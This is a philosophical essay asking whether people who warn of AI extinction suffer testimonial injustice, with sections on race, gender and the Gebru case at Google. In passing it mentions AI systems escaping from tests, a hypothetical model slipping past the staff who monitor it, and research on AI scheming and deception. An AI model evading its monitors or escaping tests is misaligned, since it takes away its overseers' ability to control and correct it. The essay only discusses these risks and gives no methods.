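On Fricker's account, Daniel has done Ruth a testimonial injustice only if he is prejudiced. The prejudice need not be about race or gender. Fricker's example of journal referees who dogmatically reject a research method is quite close to the AI case. *Facing AI extinction* (2023) points out that no safe experiment can show definitively whether an AI system will kill everyone, and that people often dismiss the concern for this reason. A hearer who refuses to consider any evidence except experiments treats Ruth's arguments much as the referees treat the method they dislike.

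But a demanding standard isn't necessarily a prejudice. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, one contributor doubts that most machine learning researchers have any particular probability of catastrophe in mind. In the contributor's view, these researchers are conservative about what they believe, and many probably dismiss the idea of catastrophe because they see little evidence for it. They are treating Ruth fairly if they would be just as unmoved by an untested claim that AI will cure every disease. But if they welcome speculation about benefits and demand experiments only for speculation about harm, something other than the evidence is influencing them.

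Even that may not be prejudice in Fricker's sense, because she requires the emotional investment behind it to be "ethically bad". De Bruin describes research on people who resist evidence because it threatens their wider outlook. Conservatives more often reject climate research that conflicts with their values, and liberals more often reject findings on gun control that conflict with theirs. In one study, people with better reasoning skills did this more. Now suppose that Daniel can't bear to listen to Ruth because he is counting on AI to find a treatment for his daughter's illness. His hope makes him a poor judge of Ruth's arguments, but it isn't ethically bad. By Fricker's definition he would be irrational but not unjust, though that would change if he enjoyed despising people like Ruth.

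If Daniel is prejudiced, the injustice is still only incidental, because the prejudice doesn't affect other parts of Ruth's life. Fricker thinks incidental injustices can still be serious. If they persistently obstruct a project that makes someone's life worth living, they may ruin that life. A campaigner who has given up her career to warn people about AI could suffer in this way, but Ruth loses very little because she has other things to talk about.

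Some philosophers don't think prejudice is essential to wronging a speaker. Perrine, in *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, argues that many hearers who discount a speaker out of prejudice do her no intrinsic harm, and suggests that hearers can harm a speaker as a knower without being prejudiced. In Carien Smith's account, which also doesn't require prejudice, people wrong scientific experts by refusing to recognise their authority on a matter within their expertise. She regards this injustice as structural because it weakens a whole scientific community, and argues that it also harms the public.

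Some warners are distinguished AI scientists, but her account protects them only partly. She thinks that scientists' authority comes from the consensus of their community, and AI scientists have no consensus about extinction. These warners can claim authority for things their colleagues accept, such as that AI systems have escaped from tests, but not for the probability that everyone will die. Sceptics can't claim authority for that probability either.

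### Contempt and attention

On Pettigrew and Rachel Fraser's view, Daniel wrongs Ruth if he relies on an unwarranted assumption that helps to mark her group as socially inferior. Pettigrew draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who distinguishes hierarchies of command, where one group has arbitrary power over another, from hierarchies of standing, where one group's interests count for more, and hierarchies of esteem, where one group is thought better of. Only esteem seems relevant to Ruth. If Daniel merely thinks she is mistaken, they can still meet as equals, as colleagues who disagree do. If he thinks doomers are gullible cult members, he ranks them below other people, and unless Ruth has earned this, he treats her unjustly, even though he has no power over her. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a viewer who disbelieves someone on television out of prejudice wrongs that person, though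 they live far away and will never know.

Pettigrew's account is less critical of people who doubt that anyone could know. In another example, a hearer underrates a speaker because he wrongly believes that her country has too little internet access for her to have found the relevant evidence. Pettigrew thinks the hearer may wrong the country but not the speaker. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* takes a similar view of forecasts of doom. It recommends judging an argument on its merits, not its proponent's credentials, and suggests that although a doctor can read a scan better than an eight-year-old, we might trust the two equally about a coming apocalypse. Someone who thinks this can doubt the evidence without thinking less of Ruth. But if he is consistent, he will give experts who say AI is safe no more weight than he gives her.

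A belief can doxastically wrong someone only if it is about them. Daniel's belief that AI won't kill everyone therefore can't wrong Ruth, but his belief that she is repeating what some blogger told her could. On Schroeder's proposal, that belief wrongs her if it is false, because it understates her part in forming her opinion. Basu's examples are harder to extend to Ruth, since they depend on a history of racial exclusion that makes certain assumptions especially hurtful.

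Ruth would probably complain that Daniel didn't treat her as an individual. Petruzella distinguishes dismissing a category of testimony from adjusting one's trust to a speaker's competence, as we do when we trust a mathematician about mathematics but not about cooking. If Daniel had looked up Ruth's past predictions and found them poor, she would have little to complain about, but he didn't look. Still, he can't investigate everybody who tells him something alarming, so the demand for individual treatment needs a limit.

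*Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* draws on T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, on which we must be able to justify our conduct to the people it affects. A hearer wrongs a speaker if she could reasonably reject any principle that would permit his response to her. The paper applies this test to prejudice about social identity, but it also works for Ruth. She could hardly reject a principle that lets people ignore extreme warnings until they hear some reason to take them seriously, because she needs it herself when people in robes come to her door to talk about a UFO. But she could reasonably reject one that lets people keep ignoring her after she has given good reasons or shown them a good record. Daniel stopped listening before she could do either, so he has probably wronged her, though no more seriously than if he had walked off in the middle of any other conversation.

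### A hearer who disapproves of his own reaction

Daniel has had no scruples about his reaction so far, and people without scruples don't face Gendler's dilemma. But Gendler says that her problem arises for any way of categorising people that is "prevalent yet disavowed". This condition covers much more than racial injustice, because the category need not be one that people are born into and its members need not be oppressed. Most of the differences between Ruth and Franklin are therefore irrelevant to the epistemic version of the dilemma, in which the hearer is the one left worse off.

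Suppose Daniel is a civil servant who summarises public submissions on AI for a minister. He firmly believes in judging arguments, not people. But he has seen many cartoons of a man with a placard announcing the end of the world, and when he reaches Ruth's submission he feels amused and starts to skim. Like Jesse Jackson's relief in the street, this reaction doesn't require him to endorse the stereotype. In a 1995 study that Gendler cites, more and less prejudiced people knew the stereotype of black Americans equally well and differed only in how far they endorsed it. She also uses the psychiatrist Joel Kovel's 1970 distinction between people who openly endorse racism and people who sincerely support equality but still react badly to members of another race.

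People who hear AI warnings differ in a similar way. Cegłowski openly recommends judging AI alarm by what the movement looks like from outside. He has no unwanted reaction to suppress, so he isn't in the dilemma, whatever we think of his advice. The civil servant does have such a reaction. He may miss a good argument if he lets it guide him, but resisting it takes effort.

A hiring panel can remove the names from applications, but nobody can hide from Daniel that Ruth is warning about extinction, because that is what her submission is about. He could still plan ahead, as Madva recommends, for example by deciding to reread a paragraph whenever he catches himself smiling at it.

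Gendler thinks that people lose something when they don't know their culture's associations, as they do when they don't know base rates. If Daniel had never absorbed the image of the doomer, he wouldn't know that the minister is likely to smile too, and he might write a less useful summary. That loss is real but small. He wouldn't lose a base rate, because nobody has one for people like Ruth.

Daniel, the civil servant, is in the situation Gendler describes, but he can get out of it fairly easily. Suppressing his reaction probably takes less effort than it would if it were about race. People in a society organised around race learn racial categories as children and see reminders of them everywhere, whereas Daniel learned about doomers as an adult and thinks of them only when somebody mentions the subject. The evidence that suppressing such associations tires people is also weak.

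A reliable count of past warnings would strengthen the analogy. If the count showed that people like Ruth are usually wrong, and Ruth is one of the careful ones, a hearer who relied on it would be following the evidence and would still give her less credence than she deserves. She could complain, as Franklin could, that the hearer had judged her by other people. But a careful nineteen-year-old driver can make the same complaint when an insurer charges him the usual rate for his age. Being judged by the faults of one's class is unpleasant but very common. Franklin's case is worse because injustice had put his class in that position, and because he and others like him had to put up with the same mistake repeatedly.

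### The swimmer and the lifeguard

People who are angry that nobody listens to AI risk warners are mostly worried about AI, and only secondarily about the warners. De Bruin discusses an example from Jeremy Wanderer that helps separate these concerns. A black lifeguard tells a white swimmer that there are dangerous sharks in the water. Because of her prejudice, she gives his word too little weight, goes in, and dies in an attack. She has wronged the lifeguard, but she suffers the worst of the harm. Goldberg, as Petruzella explains, likewise holds that a hearer can do a speaker an injustice without harming him, by failing to give him the hearing she owes him.

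In a version of the example where race plays no part, the swimmer ignores the lifeguard because she thinks lifeguards always make a fuss about sharks. She may have slighted him, but if his main complaint the next day were that she had insulted his profession, we would think he had missed the point. If she is a teacher leading twenty children into the sea, the harm falls on people who had no chance to weigh the warning for themselves. Similarly, if those who warn of AI risk are right, a minister who ignores them endangers everyone, and most of the victims will have had no part in the conversation.

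We can test where the duty to listen comes from by replacing the speaker with a machine. Suppose the warning comes from an automatic shark detector on a buoy. The detector has no feelings to hurt, but a teacher who ignores it is just as reckless as one who ignores a person, so her duty to take the warning seriously must be a duty to the children. If detectors of that make often give false alarms, she should allow for this, since the children also lose something if she keeps them out of the water all summer. For their sake, she should judge as accurately as she can how far to trust the detector.

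This seems to me the best reason to think the analogy with Gendler's dilemma fails. In the fairness version, the ethical claim belongs to the person the hearer is judging, and it conflicts with accuracy. Franklin would rather the woman didn't draw the conclusion the ratio supports. But the people who would suffer from a mistake about AI want the minister to get the answer right. They would want him to use a sound statistic showing that warners like Ruth are unreliable, and to ignore a cartoon if that was all he had.

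They would also want him to consider what is at stake. In the invented example, the hearer put the chance of danger at 17% after a warning from a discerning speaker and at 6% after one from an alarmist. If those were the chances of a shark, the teacher should keep the children out of the water either way, so she hardly needs to know which kind of lifeguard warned her. Precautions against AI could mean giving up far more than an afternoon's swimming, and whether they are worth it might depend on which figure is right. The minister therefore has a much stronger reason than a neighbour to find out who Ruth is and how her earlier predictions turned out.

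## What if the warner is discounted for race, gender or another social identity?

Suppose an AI company holds a reception for 200 people. Half are its researchers, 73 men and 27 women, and half are the researchers' partners and friends, 27 men and 73 women. Grace tells Daniel that the company's newest model could slip past the staff who monitor it, and that such models might one day kill everyone. Daniel doesn't know what she does. Since 27% of the women there are researchers, compared with 73% of the men, he would be following the evidence if he assumed that Grace was a researcher's partner or friend repeating what she had heard.

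Grace belongs to two classes. Her opinion makes her a "doomer", and nobody has counted how often doomers are right. She is also a woman, whatever her opinion, and here Daniel has a real statistic, that most AI researchers are men, which is probably due in good part to injustice. If he rejects the idea that women are worse at this work but still pictures a man when he thinks of an AI researcher, he faces Gendler's dilemma in its original form. If he acts on the statistic, he treats Grace much as the woman at the Cosmos Club treated Franklin.

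### Who works on AI

The invented party is close to the real industry. Carrier Management (2026) reports a LinkedIn analysis of roughly 15,000 companies, in which women held 27% of the AI roles at AI companies and women with AI backgrounds held 13% of the executive positions. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) cites a figure of 22% for women's share of the AI workforce, and reports that fewer than 5% of employees at Microsoft, Google and Facebook were black between 2018 and 2020.

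The proportions also vary by subject. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, looked up the 50 leading authors for each of 15 topics in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Women made up 34% of the authors on fairness, bias and ethics, but 18% on the other twelve topics. A hearer who takes ethics researchers less seriously than their colleagues will discount a larger share of the women than of the men, even if he pays no attention to gender.

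Researchers who work on catastrophic risk seem to be mostly men. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found about nine men for every woman among roughly 125 researchers, but the survey is a few years old and drew nearly all of them from a single web forum. More recently, *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, by the AI safety research fellowship MATS, reported that women made up 31% of applicants who gave their gender in summer 2026, up from 24% three cohorts earlier.

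### The women who warned early

In the Rolling Stone article *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Lorena O'Neil argues that women, many of them women of colour, had warned about AI for years before anyone listened to the prominent men who raised the alarm in 2023. Most of these women warn about discrimination, surveillance and exploited workers rather than AI risk, but hearers could discount them for their identity just as they could discount someone who warns of AI risk.

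O'Neil's main contrast is between Geoffrey Hinton, whose fears made the front page of the *New York Times*, and Timnit Gebru, a black computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. Gebru had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their tendency to repeat prejudices in their training text. Google objected to the paper, and Gebru left, though she and Google still give different accounts of her departure.

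Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints emails from Gebru and from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Gebru wrote to colleagues that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and had told the policy staff about the project before she began writing. She said her manager's manager then ordered her to retract it, and at first she could learn the objections only by having her manager read her a confidential document. She wrote that she had seen her expertise "completely dismissed". Dean told staff that the reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline, though the rules required two weeks, and that the authors had submitted it without waiting for comments. He also said they had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru threatened to leave unless Google met several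 conditions, such as naming everyone he had consulted, and Google accepted her resignation.

Gebru says that Google fired her. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday but lost access to her work email before she returned. Columbia Journalism Review noted that Google's chief executive promised to look into how she had left. Dean apologised in 2021 for how the company had handled her exit, but Google never released the results of its investigation.

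Neither account establishes why Google objected. Gebru's race and sex may have made her managers quicker to find fault with her. But critics pointed out that the paper threatened technology central to Google's business, and a company may suppress a warning because it thinks the warning is true. Dean conceded that the paper covered "valid concerns". If the motive was commercial, Google may have wronged Gebru badly without doubting her word. That would not be a testimonial injustice in Fricker's central sense.

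The contrast with Hinton is also hard to interpret. He said on CNN that Gebru's ideas were less "existentially serious" than the prospect of machines taking over, and he later told Rolling Stone that discrimination still needs urgent attention. He ranks the dangers differently from her but doesn't call her unreliable. He was more famous, and he spoke after ChatGPT had made millions of people curious about AI, so we can't attribute his better reception to race and sex alone.

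Joy Buolamwini's experience also supports O'Neil's claim. She and Gebru found that facial-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for white men. Buolamwini says people kept asking why she focused on black women, although she had tested men and women with all skin tones. They apparently mistook a general finding for a personal cause. Still, some powerful people listened to her, and in 2023 President Biden invited her to a discussion of AI's risks.

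In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) looked for neglect in the research itself by using language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race and none named black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly a matter of definition, because they usually counted work on racial bias in language models as ethics. But they also found papers showing that toxicity filters, which are meant to make AI safer, harm speakers of African American English, and those papers described the harm as an ethical problem too.

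The subjects of papers don't show whom researchers believe. By the same count, only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about controlling AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, so a subject can be rare in this literature even when many people in the field think it vital. The labels could still affect speakers. If harm to black people counts as "bias" and only extinction counts as "safety", a minister could accept everything Gebru reports and still give it the lowest priority.

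### What Grace's job does to the statistic

Daniel's figure for the party is useful only until he learns what Grace does. Imagine 100,000 women, of whom 270 are experts on AI, and 100,000 men, of whom 730 are. A man is 2.7 times as likely as a woman to be an expert, but the chance is below 1% for either. Suppose that half the experts of each sex have research posts, and that five unqualified women and five unqualified men do too. Then 135 of the 140 women with posts are experts (96.4%), as are 365 of the 370 men (98.6%). Once Daniel knows that Grace has such a post, her sex changes the chance that she is an expert by only about two percentage points.

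Even that may be too much. If fewer women than men apply for research posts, fewer unqualified women should get them. If two got posts instead of five, 98.5% of the women would be experts and the gap would almost disappear. As Smith said of accurate stereotypes, the statistic has to describe the right group, which here is women with research posts.

Women made up 29% of MATS applicants across four cohorts, but they met the mentors' standard at nearly the same rate as men (7.8% versus 8.2%). Mentors may have misjudged applicants of either sex, so these rates are an imperfect measure of ability, but they do suggest that women can be scarce in a field without being worse at it.

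Suppose that, in the earlier example of a warning about a catastrophe, Daniel starts with a 5% estimate that the danger is real. An expert's warning multiplies his odds by four, while unqualified people give the warning half the time whether or not the danger is real. If he knows only that Grace is a woman at the party, her warning should raise his estimate to about 7%, while a man's would raise it to 12%. Once he knows that she has a research post, her warning should raise it to about 16%, compared with 17% for a man in the same post. If Daniel learns about her job and stays at 7%, he can't justify that estimate by pointing out that most AI researchers are men.

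### Suspicion of prominent men

Some critics instead discount warners for being white, male or rich. In her 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, the researcher Kate Crawford called fears of superintelligence a distraction from discrimination by existing systems. Boing Boing reposted her remark that the loudest voices on the subject were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an artificial "apex predator". Rumman Chowdhury, who once ran Twitter's AI ethics team, told Rolling Stone that "doomers" worry about AI setting off a nuclear weapon because they are rich, white or male enough to escape structural inequality.

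Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, record a blunter version. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. One guest, whom their catalogue doesn't name, argued that prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around and that a cleverer machine threatens their status and identity. According to this guest, that is why they campaign to hold AI back, and their talk of extinction reflects male anxiety more than any real danger. Koçak and colleagues list this among the arguments behind 209 conclusions about existential risk, without judging whether it is sound.

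Some men may warn of AI risk because they fear for their status, but being a man doesn't distinguish warners from sceptics, since most prominent sceptics are men too. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, so being an eminent man can't explain why Hinton is afraid. Pride could also make a scientist who has spent his life building AI reluctant to believe that it is dangerous. As with financial motives, nobody seems to have measured whether men who fear for their status raise more false alarms.

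Knowing a warner's motive also doesn't settle the disputed questions. Koçak and colleagues looked for the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists on existential risk, and about two-thirds of those they found were about causes or forecasts. One is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Learning that Hinton dreads being outsmarted wouldn't help anyone answer that question.

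Chowdhury's remark makes more sense as a point about attention. People tend to notice the dangers that could reach them, and a field with nine men for every woman may overlook some that mostly affect others. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes a similar complaint in a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She thinks some arguments about existential risk imply that everyone should wait until the most privileged people are in danger before counting a risk as big enough. Whittaker can say this without doubting any of Hinton's warning, because she is objecting to his priorities.

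### Does equality protect the advantaged?

If Grace shouldn't lose credence for being a woman, it seems that Hinton shouldn't lose it for being a man. Yet many egalitarians would see little injustice in his case. Pettigrew and Fraser object to assumptions that mark a group as inferior, and a joke about anxious professors hardly does that to men. Fricker would probably call any injustice here incidental, since the same suspicion won't hurt Hinton in a courtroom or a job interview. Some would add that audiences already give famous men too much credence, so a discount only brings it down to what they deserve.

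The opposite answer is that equality forbids discounting anyone's testimony for race or sex. Under the test Scanlon's theory suggests, Hinton could reasonably reject a principle that lets people ignore his reasons because he is a man, even if he has little to lose. The discount also applies to men who aren't prominent, such as a student who shares Hinton's fears but has none of his influence. A man who warns may also have less standing among his colleagues than critics assume. According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley.

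The second answer seems right about whether these men have a complaint, and the first about how serious it is. If audiences trust Hinton too much because he is famous, they should lower their trust to the level his evidence and record support. His excess fame gives them no reason to trust him less than that because he is a man.

The epistemic version of Gendler's dilemma doesn't depend on who is right about this. If a woman believes in ignoring race and sex but catches herself thinking "another rich white man" as Hinton begins to speak, she has to manage an unwanted association, just as Daniel does.

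### Would he believe it from someone else?

Daniel may not know why he doubts Grace. He can ask himself whether he would believe the same warning from a man with her job. If he would, he believes Grace less because she is a woman. If he would doubt the man equally, he can imagine Grace telling him that the model is perfectly safe. If he would accept this without question, his doubt is about the warning, or about the sort of person he thinks gives such warnings.

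He should also vary her sex and her opinion together, because he may be prejudiced against women who warn but not against women in general. He might trust a reassuring woman as much as a reassuring man, and take a man's warning seriously, but hear a woman's warning as hysteria. Marge Sherwood faced something like this when she accused Tom Ripley.

Gebru asked in her email whether her treatment was standard procedure, or "does it just happen to people like me". Dean wrote in his email that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru or her Google co-authors, which suggests that her identity alone didn't block a paper. To learn whether her identity mattered in the case of this paper, we would need to know how Google treated white men who criticised its products as sharply.

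Imagining the same warning from another speaker is not a very reliable test of bias. Cao and colleagues found that people condemn others for using base rates but use them themselves, so Daniel may sincerely predict that he would treat a man the same way and be wrong. An experimenter could test this more reliably by giving many readers the same warning under different names.

An organisation can also test for bias by hiding names and comparing the results. MATS moved to a partly blind review in summer 2026. If reviewers had been marking women down, the share of women who met the standard should have risen. In the three cohorts before the change, 8.4% of the women and 8.1% of the men met it, and afterwards 7.0% of the women and 8.3% of the men did. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and MATS centralised its review at the same time, so the figures are only weak evidence that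 reviewers had not been marking women down.

Treating two speakers alike may not be perfectly accurate either. If women have had to overcome more to get research posts, as in the reasoning Saul describes, Daniel would judge most accurately by trusting Grace a little more than her male colleague. He would then have to decide whether that was fair to the man.
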